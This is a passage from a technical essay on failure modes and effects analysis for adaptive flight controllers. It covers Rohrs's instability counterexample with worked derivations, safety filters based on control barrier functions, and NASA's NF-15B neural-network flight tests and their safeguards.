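If Dydek and colleagues are right, the accident began with a fairly ordinary failure. An analyst could have listed it on a worksheet in 1961 as "right tail panel, partial loss of effect" and scored it 10 for severity. That entry would have given the engineers a reason to simulate the failure, though it would not have shown that the adaptive gains were inadequate to deal with it.

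According to the flight-data account, the worksheet could have included more of the events that led to the crash and still missed the accident. Most of the individual steps could be listed, but several would have scored low, because losing the automatic reaction controls is a nuisance to a pilot who knows about it and has a manual set to hand. The danger came from the order of the steps, which an FMEA doesn't capture because it has no column for earlier events. The disarmed rockets let the nose drift, the drift led to the spin, the spin drove the gain to its maximum, and the recovery brought the aircraft into dense air with the gain still at that setting.

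The gyroscope detector is an awkward case for FMEA because it is the sort of safeguard an analyst using the method would recommend. An analyst who lists "gyroscope fails and reports a high rate" will ask for a circuit to detect that failure. The circuit then needs its own row, and to fill it in properly the analyst has to imagine an aircraft that is already out of control.

NASA later returned to the X-15's ideas for its Space Launch System rocket, with a more cautious design. The NASA article describes a fixed-gain controller with an added adaptive part. The adaptive part makes the controller respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude, and less strongly when unwanted frequencies appear. Its designers tied it directly to classical stability margins and in 2013 tested it on an F/A-18 over more than 100 simulated launch trajectories. Because the core controller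 is fixed, an analyst can at least state a gain margin.

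## Rohrs's counterexample to stability proofs for adaptive control

The designers of the X-15's MH-96 had simulators and flight tests, but no proof that the system would stay stable. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had stability proofs for a family of adaptive controllers. The proofs showed that, under certain assumptions, the difference between the plant's actual and desired behavior would shrink to zero, whatever the plant's unknown properties were.

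In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, simulated one of the simplest of these controllers, added a small lag to the plant, and found that the loop went unstable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues published the definitive version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), after several years of argument at conferences. Their example matters for listing failures because a stability proof is almost a complete list. If every assumption holds, instability cannot occur and needs no row in the worksheet.

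### The reference model and the update law

In model-reference adaptive control, a small simulation called the reference model runs alongside the plant and responds to each command as the designer would like the plant to respond. The MH-96's model circuit did the same job. The tracking error is *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ, where *y* is the plant's output and *y*ₘ is the model's. The controller computes its command to the actuator, *u*, with two adjustable gains:

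*u* = *c* · *r* − *f* · *y*

Here *r* is the pilot's command, *c* is the command gain and *f* is the feedback gain. An update law continuously changes *c* and *f* using *e*.

*Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) introduces adaptive control using the example of an aircraft's roll. Air resistance on the wings slows the roll, and the ailerons drive it. The designer knows the form of the equation for the roll but not its two coefficients, which change with speed, altitude and damage.

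### The proof, line by line

Take a first-order plant, in which *a* and *b* are unknown numbers:

d*y*/d*t* = −*a* · *y* + *b* · *u*

This line assumes that the plant has no other dynamics, nothing disturbs it, the sensor measures *y* exactly, and the actuator delivers whatever *u* the controller commands. The last assumption did not hold for the X-15's actuators.

The reference model has the same form, with numbers that the designer picks and with *a*ₘ greater than zero:

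d*y*ₘ/d*t* = −*a*ₘ · *y*ₘ + *b*ₘ · *r*

Substituting the controller into the plant gives

d*y*/d*t* = −(*a* + *b* · *f*) · *y* + *b* · *c* · *r*

This equals the model when *f* = *f*₀ = (*a*ₘ − *a*)/*b* and *c* = *c*₀ = *b*ₘ/*b*. The designer cannot calculate these ideal gains without knowing *a* and *b*. The proof requires only that they exist, which they do here because the plant and the model have the same form.

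Now write *F* = *f* − *f*₀ and *C* = *c* − *c*₀ for the errors in the gains. Subtracting the model from the plant leaves

d*e*/d*t* = −*a*ₘ · *e* + *b* · (*C* · *r* − *F* · *y*)

The next step follows a method of the Russian mathematician Lyapunov. It needs a quantity *V*, something like an energy, that is zero only when all the errors are zero and that never increases. The usual choice is

*V* = ½*e*² + (*b*/2γ) · (*C*² + *F*²)

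where γ sets the speed of adaptation. *V* can serve this purpose only if *b* is positive, so the designer must know in which direction a command pushes the plant. Differentiating gives

d*V*/d*t* = −*a*ₘ · *e*² + *b* · *C* · (*e* · *r* + (1/γ) · d*c*/d*t*) − *b* · *F* · (*e* · *y* − (1/γ) · d*f*/d*t*)

This line assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant, since otherwise the ideal gains would move and add terms. The designer then chooses the update law that makes both brackets vanish:

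d*c*/d*t* = −γ · *e* · *r*  and  d*f*/d*t* = γ · *e* · *y*

This leaves d*V*/d*t* = −*a*ₘ · *e*², which is never positive. *V* therefore cannot grow, and the error and both gains stay within limits that depend on their starting values. If the command *r* also stays within limits, a further standard step shows that *e* goes to zero.

The conclusion holds for any γ, however large, which should make an engineer suspicious, because no real machine tolerates unlimited adaptation speed. It also doesn't determine the final gains. Once *e* is zero, *V* stops falling, so *c* and *f* can settle at any pair of values that gives zero error.

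### A small extra lag

Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a plant that was nominally 2/(*s* + 1). In this notation *s* stands for differentiation with respect to time, so the expression is shorthand for d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*u*. The simulated plant also contained the factor

229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229)

For slow signals this factor is close to 1. It delays them by about 0.13 seconds, while the plant takes a second to complete most of its step response. A designer who fitted a model to slow tests could easily leave the factor out.

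The lag grows with frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the first-order part delays a sine wave by 86.4 degrees and the extra factor delays it by another 93.6. The total delay of 180 degrees inverts the wave, so feedback that normally opposes an oscillation reinforces it. The plant reduces the wave's amplitude to about one seventeenth at this frequency, so a feedback gain of 17 returns the wave at full size.

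The same limit follows from the equation of the closed loop. With a fixed feedback gain *f*, the loop's motions decay only if all the roots of

*s*³ + 31*s*² + 259*s* + (229 + 458*f*)

have negative real parts. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this requires 31 × 259 to exceed 229 + 458*f*, so *f* must be below 7,800/458, or about 17.0.

An earlier version of the paper, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), gives the reference model the denominator *s* + 3. The nominal plant needs a feedback gain of 1 to match that speed. The unmodelled lag would be harmless with a fixed controller at this gain, because the gain margin would be 17 and aerospace engineers commonly ask for 2.

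### What the simulations showed

The simulations started from *f* = 0.65 and *c* = 1.14, with γ = 1. (The feedback gain has the opposite sign in the papers.) Disturbances entered at the plant's output, where the controller measures it.

| Command | Disturbance | Result | Length of plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable | 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability seen | 20 s |
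| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable | 72 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seems to settle, *f* drifts, then unstable | 560 s |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Output settles with an error, *f* drifts, then unstable | 1,120 s |

All four failures start with the multiplication in the update law. When *e* and *y* both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product contains a constant:

sin(ω*t*) · sin(ω*t* + φ) = ½ cos φ − ½ cos(2ω*t* + φ)

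The controller integrates this product to get the gain. The second term only makes the gain oscillate, but the constant term makes it ramp for as long as the two waves persist.

In the first run, the plant cannot follow the model at 16.1 radians per second, so the error contains a wave of that frequency. The ramping gains multiply the same wave in the output and send a growing correction to the plant, which inverts it, so the correction adds to the error. The growth is linear at first, then very fast once the total gain around this path exceeds one. Rohrs and colleagues report that the gains at that moment are still "well within the region of stability" for the linearised system. An engineer who froze them there in simulation and computed a margin would have found a stable loop. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees, and the loop settles.

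The runs with a slower or constant disturbance fail by parameter drift, and the constant case can be worked out by hand. With no command, the model's output is zero, so the error equals the measured output and the update law becomes d*f*/d*t* = *e*². Feedback reduces the offset of 3 to an error of 3/(1 + 2*f*), which is never zero, so the gain keeps rising. If the loop stays close to equilibrium as the gain rises, *f* takes about 800 seconds to go from 0.65 to 17, which fits the published run.

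Rohrs and colleagues write that a smaller disturbance only delays the instability, and that the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. By that rule, an offset of 0.3 would take 100 times as long to cause instability, about 22 hours. Two-hour test flights with the gains reset before each would therefore miss the failure, while a plant that runs for months without a reset would reach it in a day.

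They also tried a less damped extra lag, 100/(*s*² + 8*s* + 100), with a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8*t*. The gain drifted more slowly but started closer to the stability limit, which is about 4.4 for this lag with the same first-order plant. How long the system stays stable therefore depends on the size of the disturbance and the distance to the limit, neither of which the designer knows.

The assumptions in the proof are a useful source of rows for the FMEA worksheet. "Sensor has a constant offset" and "plant has an unmodelled lag" are ordinary entries. In a fixed controller with a gain of 1, an analyst would correctly score the offset as minor because it makes the output slightly wrong. In the adaptive controller, the same offset leads to instability, but only when the lag is also present, and an FMEA does not combine rows.

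### How much the example proves

Rohrs and colleagues base their argument on the facts that every plant has unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies and that every plant is subject to disturbances, even if only mains hum. The proofs for more general plants require a property called strict positive realness, which among other things keeps the phase of the error loop within 90 degrees of zero. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note that small "parasitic" time constants can destroy this property.

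In 1983 the group wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed how they reacted to disturbances and steady errors. By 1985 the group had softened this conclusion and accepted the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. They called such arrangements "safety nets", and the runtime monitors of recent aircraft follow the same idea. In the 1983 version, the group also thanked two colleagues for finding errors in the simulation results of earlier versions, which the group then corrected.

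Karl Johan Åström, who had helped to invent another branch of adaptive control, wrote a commentary printed after the paper. He accepted the simulations but disputed the explanation. He attributed the trouble to having the controller learn two numbers from data that determine only one. Under a constant command *r*, the nominal plant's output settles at 2*c* · *r*/(1 + 2*f*), which equals *r* whenever *c* = *f* + ½. This holds for *c* = 1.5 and *f* = 1, and also for *c* = 17.5 and *f* = 17. Nothing holds the gains at one point on this line, so any disturbance makes them drift along it while the average output stays correct.

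The cure on this account is persistent excitation. The signals *r* and *y* are persistently exciting if there are a window length *T* and a positive number α such that, over every window of that length,

∫ (*v*₁ · *r* + *v*₂ · *y*)² d*t* ≥ α

for every pair of weights with *v*₁² + *v*₂² = 1. Constant signals fail the test, because some pair of weights makes the bracket zero. A sine wave added to the command passes it, provided that the output's wave is out of step with the command's. Åström suggests monitoring the excitation, and either adding a perturbation or switching adaptation off when it is poor. He sums this up as the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

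Rohrs and colleagues replied that the sinusoidal command that caused the failure in their first run counts as exciting by the usual measure. The excitation has to be strong at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh any input at high frequencies. They add that even an adequately excited system may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. Their reply shows that not every exciting signal will do, though I would not call it a refutation of Åström, who also specified low frequencies.

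Without enough excitation, an adaptive loop can show bursting. The gains drift unnoticed for a long time until the loop becomes unstable and oscillates. The oscillation supplies the missing excitation, which may drive the gains back to sensible values. The loop then goes quiet and the drift begins again. To a maintenance crew, this looks like an intermittent fault that has vanished by the time they test for it. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists bursting, the MIT rule and Rohrs's example among the failures that theorists had to explain and remedy before engineers could trust the technology. He describes Rohrs's example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms.

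### Repairs to the update law

Theorists responded with changes to the update law. The constant offset of 3 shows what most of them do.

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the gain in the example stops at 7, well below the 17 at which the loop is unstable. With a threshold of 0.05, the gain would have to reach 29.5 before adaptation stopped. The designer therefore needs to know a bound on the disturbance in advance. A large threshold is safe but leaves a permanent error.

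Leakage adds a term that pulls each gain towards zero or a prior guess, so that d*f*/d*t* = *e*² − σ*f* in the example. With σ = 0.01 the gain settles near 5.8. With σ = 0.0001 the pull is too weak, and the gain still passes 17. Leakage needs no explicit bound on the disturbance, but it acts all the time. In quiet periods the gains gradually decay from their adapted values, and if the plant needs feedback to stay stable, this decay can itself set off a burst.

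Projection keeps the gains inside a fixed range by discarding any update that would take them out of it. This is the gain cap from the aircraft worksheet, and it has the same weakness. Even if every fixed gain in the range is safe, the gains can still cause trouble while they are changing, as the run at 16.1 radians per second showed. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, addresses this for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. Its proof can use the properties of a linear system when a parameter lies on the boundary of the range.

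Normalisation divides the update by a measure of signal size, such as 1 + *y*², so that large signals cannot cause very fast adaptation. It relies on the effect of the unmodelled dynamics staying small relative to that measure. It does little against slow drift. In the example it delays the instability by only about 16 seconds in 800, because the signals are small for most of the drift. Designers therefore combine it with another repair.

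L1 adaptive control estimates the unknown quantities quickly but passes the resulting command through a low-pass filter before it reaches the actuator, so fast learning is less likely to excite the unmodelled dynamics. The guarantee requires known bounds on the uncertainty and a filter that meets a condition derived from those bounds. Critics object that with very fast adaptation the scheme behaves much like a fixed linear controller, and that the filter reduces performance somewhat. Rohrs and colleagues had rejected filtering the plant's output or the error instead. They found that filtering the error only moved the destabilising input to a lower frequency.

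Robustness margins took much longer to develop than the repairs. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes practically meaningful margins as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for linear plants with measured states. *New Results in Robust Adaptive Control* (2015), which grew out of a 2005 lecture by Rohrs's co-author Michael Athans, concludes that "the solution to the adaptive control problem is still not available".

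### Safety filters that learn

A stable controller can still do harm. For example, a drone may hit a wall before its path-following error dies away. Since the 2010s, engineers have used control barrier functions to handle constraints like this.

A barrier function *h* measures how much room the plant has left. It is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. In every safe state, some available command must satisfy

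d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α · *h*

where α is a positive number. A safety filter takes the command the controller wants and changes it as little as it can while respecting this inequality. Suppose a drone has 10 metres to spare before a wall and α is 0.5 per second. The filter lets it approach at 5 metres a second, then at 1 metre a second when 2 metres remain, and the drone never arrives. (This drone sets its speed directly. For one that sets its acceleration, engineers use a high-order version with further derivatives.)

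The inequality depends on a model. If a wind that the model omits pushes the drone towards the wall at 1 metre a second, the gap closes at 0.5*h* + 1, and the drone hits the wall after about 3.6 seconds even though the filter works as designed. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) names wind and payload changes as disturbances that can void the guarantee in this way.

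Adaptive safety filters learn the unknown part of the model during operation. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, use an update law of the kind derived above, with projection, and add a buffer to the barrier condition. The buffer depends on the tracking error and on how wrong the parameter estimates could still be. It goes to zero as the tracking error does, so the plant can eventually operate close to its limit. They prove, without requiring persistent excitation, that a plant that starts safe with some margin stays safe.

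Their theorem assumes that the controller measures the plant's full state and that the only unknowns are constant parameters. These parameters must lie in a known set, multiply known functions and act through the same channel as the command. The plant equation includes no external disturbance or unmodelled dynamics. The theorem covers neither Rohrs's extra lag nor his sensor offset, so the proof gives no assurance on his plant, though the design might still work there.

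Pan and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier robust adaptive filters, which assume that the missing dynamics equal a known matrix multiplied by a constant unknown vector. In practice the matrix may be unavailable and the disturbance may vary, and then the guarantee no longer holds. They also report that one common version, which learns from a stored history of data, needs extensive tuning. They are promoting a rival method, but their point about assumptions follows from the equations. Their method trains a neural network on recent flight data. A 38-gram quadrotor using it in an 18 km/h wind stayed further from an obstacle after it had encountered the wind once. Safety analysts worry most about the first exposure, and the improvement came only after that.

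Their next paper, *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), adds a statistical bound. The method compares the network's recent predictions with what happened and derives a range that should contain the true disturbance with a chosen probability. The filter then guards against the worst case in that range. It computes commands 100 times a second, updates the range 10 times a second and updates the network twice a second. The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory change smoothly. Since the range comes from recent errors, it may not contain a gust unlike anything in the recent record.

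The chosen probability is difficult to convert into an occurrence score because an FMEA needs the chance of a collision per flight, while the basic statistical result applies to one new data point at a time. At 95%, with a new range ten times a second and independent misses, the disturbance would fall outside the range about once every two seconds. Most misses would be harmless because the drone is seldom near an obstacle. To estimate the chance of a collision, an analyst would have to know how long a miss can last, and how close to the wall it can happen, before it matters.

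## NASA's F-15 flights with a neural network that learned in the air

In 2006 NASA began testing a modified F-15 fighter with a controller that learned in flight. The programme, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to help a pilot keep flying after a control surface jammed or damage changed the aircraft's aerodynamics, without giving the controller any information about what had gone wrong. The controller used several of the repairs that theorists devised after Rohrs's example, including dead zones, leakage and limits on the learned gains. A stability proof showed that its errors and learned gains would stay bounded.

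### What the network added

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the aircraft in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. It had small wings called canards ahead of the main wing, four parallel flight control channels and no mechanical backup. As on the X-15, the pilot's stick fed a reference model that set the desired rotation. A method called dynamic inversion then worked backwards through simplified equations of motion to find the surface movements that would produce this rotation. Because the equations were approximate, the controller also corrected the remaining error based on its current size, accumulated total and rate of change.

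The neural network added a further correction. There were in fact three networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, and each put out an angular acceleration that the controller added to its own command. The name suggests something more elaborate than what flew. The designers had removed the steps that multiplied inputs together, so each output was a plain weighted sum:

*U* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

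Here the *b*s are inputs and the *w*s are adjustable weights. The pitch network had seven inputs: the commands for pitch, roll and yaw, the pitch error, the running total of that error, the angle of attack and a constant. The roll network had six inputs and the yaw network ten, so everything the system learned was in 23 weights. A weight on the pitch error acts as extra feedback gain. A weight on the roll command lets the pitch network cancel the pitching that a roll command causes in a damaged aircraft.

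Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the learning rule, which the software applied 80 times a second:

d*w*/d*t* = −*G* · (*Z* · *b* + *L* · |*Z*| · *w*)

*Z* is a learning signal computed from the error, *G* sets the learning speed, and *L* sets the leakage strength. The first term multiplies the error by an input, as in the update law from Rohrs's example. The leakage is proportional to the error, so the weights do not decay in quiet flight as they do with the simpler kind of leakage.

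Each weight had an upper and a lower limit, and each input to the learning rule had a dead zone. To size the dead zones, the designers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft in the simulator and set each threshold at 120% of the errors they saw, a choice that later caused trouble.

### The failures NASA simulated

The team used software to simulate two kinds of failure. The first made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft close to neutral stability. The software multiplied the signal controlling this movement by a factor, which was 1 in normal flight, and lowering the factor made the aircraft harder to stabilise. The handling tests in 2006 went down to −0.5, and later flights to −1.75.

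The second failure froze the left half of the horizontal tail, either at its current trim position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching effect and a good deal of roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that moving the stick forwards or backwards made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

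The cockpit menus allowed about 450 configurations, but the team flew only a small subset. Engaging the network with a failure could take 14 switch and button presses. The control room cleared each selection beforehand and confirmed it from the aircraft's instruments, to prevent the crew from choosing the wrong configuration.

### One worst case

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the team's hazard analysis. The network ran on a single research computer, which fed a flight control system that was otherwise fourfold redundant. The team considered the worst case to be a hardover, in which the network suddenly commands a large control surface movement and holds it. This could overload the structure or injure the pilot. The project pilot also required that a disengagement disturb the aircraft by no more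 than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

This approach avoids having to list everything that can go wrong inside a learning system. A hardover could come from a memory fault, a coding error or badly learned weights, but its effect on the aircraft is the same, so one protection covers them all.

The engineers simulated the manoeuvres planned for flight, such as tight turns and rolls, and inserted a hardover at half-second intervals, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If the predicted load exceeded 80% of the structure's design limit, they did not fly the test unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs cleared it. The earlier flights in 2006 had used a stricter planning limit of 70%, which the aileron loads exceeded in a few cases, reaching 84%. The aileron actuators were too weak to break the ailerons, so these loads were less of a concern.

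### Limiting the network's authority

The first safety monitor switched back to the conventional controller whenever the aircraft left a set range of conditions, for example when its angle of attack exceeded 12 degrees. It worked poorly against a hardover. In a simulated pitch hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor left the network engaged because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit.

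The team therefore added a floating limiter, which watched the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It worked as follows:

1. The limiter placed a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the network liked.
2. The window moved to re-centre itself on the command, but only at a limited speed. This let the network make the large, slow adjustment that a jammed tail requires.
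3. If the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter held it to the window's speed, started a timer and told the network to stop learning.
4. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengaged the network.
5. A command beyond a fixed outer limit disengaged the network at once.

In one setting, the limiter's pitch window could move at 90 degrees per second cubed, so a runaway command could push it only 9 degrees per second squared in the 0.1 seconds before disengagement. The outer limit was 300 degrees per second squared. In a simulation with a canard factor of −0.5, a hardover without the limiter took the aircraft to 11 g and loaded the forward fuselage to more than twice its design limit. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g.

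One of the limiter's two weaknesses was that, by design, it would let a moderate oscillation through. It allowed fast changes inside the window because, as Larson and colleagues explain, such commands do not go in one direction long enough to cause problems. That is true of structural loads, but an oscillation can cause problems even though it keeps changing direction.

The other weakness is that the right speed for the window depended on the failure, so the engineers tuned it in the simulator for each failure type and size. During the first three seconds after the tail froze, the roll window could move at 150 degrees per second cubed if the panel was at trim, but at 430 if it was 4 degrees off. The software could use the right speed because the crew had selected the failure from a menu. Missile damage would not be on a menu, so designers would have to choose one speed for every failure or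 find a way to identify the damage.

The team had also wanted to run a model of the structural loads on board as a monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues add that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway, since the team had to adjust its limits after comparing them with flight data.

### Rows for a neural network

Larson and colleagues' list of software checks also includes failure modes and effects testing, in which engineers insert faults and see how the system responds. The engineers still need a list of faults to insert. At the time, no accepted guidance covered the risks specific to neural networks, and analysts had to adapt methods meant for other software.

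One way to adapt an FMEA is to treat the parts of the learning process as the items to analyze. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes several ways learning can go wrong, and the F-15 flights showed others.

| Item and failure mode | Cause | Effect | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: carries the same error that drives the learning | Choice of signal in the design | Weight grows in one direction until the loop oscillates | Choose a different input |
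| Weights: settle on a poor solution | Starting values near a false minimum of the error | Weak or wrong correction | Controlled starting values |
| Learning rate: too high | Gain set without allowing for delays | Weights overshoot and the aircraft oscillates | Slow the learning during large commands |
| Learning data: mostly noise | Steady flight with little control activity | Weights fit the noise | Dead zone |
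| Dead zone: blocks a needed correction | Threshold based on a healthy aircraft | A bad weight stays uncorrected | Smaller threshold |
| Convergence: weights keep changing | Continued manoeuvring | Loop gain rises and stability margin falls | Limits on the weights |
| Output: hardover | Any fault | Overload of the structure or pilot | Floating limiter |
| Output: wrong correction of moderate size | Not stated | Anything from poor handling to loss of control | Pilot disengages the network |

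The first five rows each name a cause that an engineer can look for and change. The row on false minima applies mainly to networks with several layers, since fitting a weighted sum to fixed data has no false minimum. The convergence row is borderline, because the aircraft is meant to manoeuvre. The two output rows only restate "wrong output", but the hardover row is still useful because its effect is specific enough to design a limiter around. The only response to the last row is to have a pilot ready to press a button.

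A worksheet like this would have contained less in 2005. NASA found the cause listed in the dead-zone row by analysing flight data. Even the good rows have no occurrence score, for the same reason that the adapted-gain row has none.

### The Confidence Tool

A monitor that detected unreliable weights would improve the detection score. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed such a monitor, the Confidence Tool, for the F-15 programme. It uses Bayesian statistics to assign each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and narrows or widens the range as data arrive. It then calculates how much the network's output could vary as a result.

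For a single weight the calculation is simple. If the weight is 0.5 give or take 0.1 and the input is 20, the output is 10 give or take 2. With several weights, the variance of the output is

σ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ *b*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ · *S*ᵢⱼ

where *S*ᵢⱼ describes how the uncertainties in weights *i* and *j* vary together. A measurement-noise term can be added to this. A large input makes the output uncertain if it multiplies a poorly known weight.

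Gupta and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The interval around the network's output was narrow in normal flight and widened sharply after the failure. The interval narrowed again as the pilot moved the stick and the network adapted, which they took as a clear sign that the network was learning to compensate for the failure.

The evidence is one simulated case. A narrow interval shows that the data constrain the weights tightly, but it doesn't show that the aircraft handles well. The interval can be narrow even when the network's correction makes an oscillation worse, and weights that have stopped changing because of a dead zone may look the same as weights that have finished learning.

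### What the pilots found

Two pilots rated the aircraft at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for loss of control. Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, and 7 or worse means the pilot cannot do the task adequately. The two tasks were to hold formation with another aircraft and to keep a gunsight on an aircraft in a 3 g turn. The table gives the ratings for fine tracking, with separate ratings for pitch and roll where the pilot gave them.

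| Simulated failure | Task | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard factor −0.5 | Formation | A | 3 | 2 |
| Canard factor −0.5 | Formation | B | 4 | 2 |
| Canard factor −0.5 | 3 g turn | B | 2 pitch, 3 roll | 1.5 pitch, 4 roll |
| Tail frozen at trim | Formation | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Tail frozen at trim | Formation | B | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Tail frozen 2° off | Formation | A | 3 | 2 |
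| Tail frozen 2° off | Formation | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Tail frozen 2° off | 3 g turn | B | 2.5 pitch, 3 roll | 6 pitch, 6 roll |
| Tail frozen 4° off | Formation | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

The network mostly helped with the canard failure, although the failure was milder in flight than in the simulator and left little room for improvement. Gupta and colleagues had concluded from their own simulations of canard failures that the network should not affect handling after the initial disturbance, but Pilot B's roll ratings in the 3 g turn were inconsistent with that conclusion.

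With the frozen tail, learning made several ratings worse. Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. He said that with the tail frozen at trim, the coupling between pitch and roll was "worse and far more noticeable" when the network was on. Pilot A, flying the same failure, thought the network had reduced the coupling.

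Single ratings are weak evidence here because there were only two pilots and few repeats. Pilot A, for example, first rated the aircraft 5 with the tail frozen at trim, but a fault in a control channel ended the flight before he could engage the network. On a later flight with the same failure and learning still off, he rated it 3. He had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without noticing. If the first flight had gone as planned, the testers might have credited the network with his improvement. Practice also makes Pilot B's results more worrying, because the pilots flew each failure without the network first and had more practice by the time they engaged it.

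The floating limiter caused no nuisance disengagements in normal flying, but it disengaged the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. Simulations had suggested this might happen, because the limiter sometimes tripped within a few computing cycles of engagement. All the disengagements in flight were gentle.

### How a safeguard caused the roll oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by putting the weights from each flight into a linear model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. With the tail frozen 2 degrees off, the main cause was the weight that fed roll into the pitch network, which had reached 0.33. When they set it to zero, the roll response looked normal again, but the unwanted pitching from roll commands increased because the learned weight had been reducing it.

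A weight in the roll network could have offset the side effect. In the model, moving it from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The weight had not moved because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone throughout the task, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The designers had sized the dead zone for a healthy aircraft, where errors of that size were harmless.

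Burken and colleagues explain that the designers used weight limits and large dead zones to contain the growth of a network weight. One of the network's inputs contained the controller's own error correction, and the learning signal came from the same error. The two usually had the same sign, so their product pushed the weight in one direction, much as the squared error did in Rohrs's example with a constant offset. A delay of four or five computing cycles (50 to 62 milliseconds) between the network and the flight computer caused errors to persist that no weight could remove. The weight could then grow until the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation would make it grow faster. The dead zones prevented this failure but allowed another, as the X-15's gyroscope detector had.

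The hazard analysis covered neither the oscillation nor its cause. An analyst could have written "dead zone too large" on a worksheet beforehand, but would probably have entered the effect as "network learns less" and rated its severity low. To foresee the oscillation, the analyst would have had to notice that one network could learn while its neighbour could not. Standard handling criteria did predict a pilot-induced oscillation with the tail frozen and the network off, so the general danger was expected.

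### Weights that did not settle

Later flights tested the destabilised aircraft with the network on, at canard factors down to −1.5. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how far the gain of the pitch loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The clearest benefit in the programme came at −1.5, where this margin was 1.7 decibels (an 18% fall in gain) without learning and 5.0 decibels (a 44% fall) with it.

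But the weights kept changing. Near the end of each test, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed to measure the aircraft's response. The aircraft could not follow the fastest movements, and the network adapted to correct the resulting error, as the controller did in Rohrs's first run. When the pilot repeated the sweep, the loop gain rose again and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft now followed its reference model more closely, but it had less margin against oscillation at high frequencies, and further increases in gain could have made the structure vibrate. Bosworth notes that a gust or a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

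The learning rule had no measure of stability margin, so it responded to a shrinking margin only once the aircraft started to oscillate. The margins were calculated with the weights fixed at their average during the sweep, a choice Bosworth calls somewhat arbitrary. They therefore only approximate the margins of the controller that flew, whose weights kept changing.

### The redesign

Burken and colleagues changed the network's inputs to remove the controller's error correction. They also replaced the separate dead zones in each axis with a single one, which in roll was an error of 2 degrees a second. The new inputs needed faster learning, which risked instability during large commands, so the team added normalisation:

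*Ĝ* = *G* / (1 + *b*ᵀ*Rb*)

Here *b* is the list of inputs and *R* sets how strongly each input slows the learning. The team also made the weights decay gradually and based the yaw correction on the aircraft's sideslip.

With the tail frozen at trim, the pilot rolled the aircraft from one bank angle to another. Without learning, the roll-rate error peaked at about 14 degrees a second. The original network did no better and was possibly worse, while the redesigned one halved the peak error to 7. The average rating for fine tracking in formation was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings to be definitive.

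The redesign solved a problem that NASA had already seen, and the team reported its success on the same type of failure that had exposed the problem. This gives little evidence about how the controller would handle failures that nobody has simulated, which were the reason for using a learning controller. Bomben and colleagues had made a similar point after the 2006 flights, writing that the amount of tuning the system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

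## Hazard analysis of a reinforcement-learning drone controller

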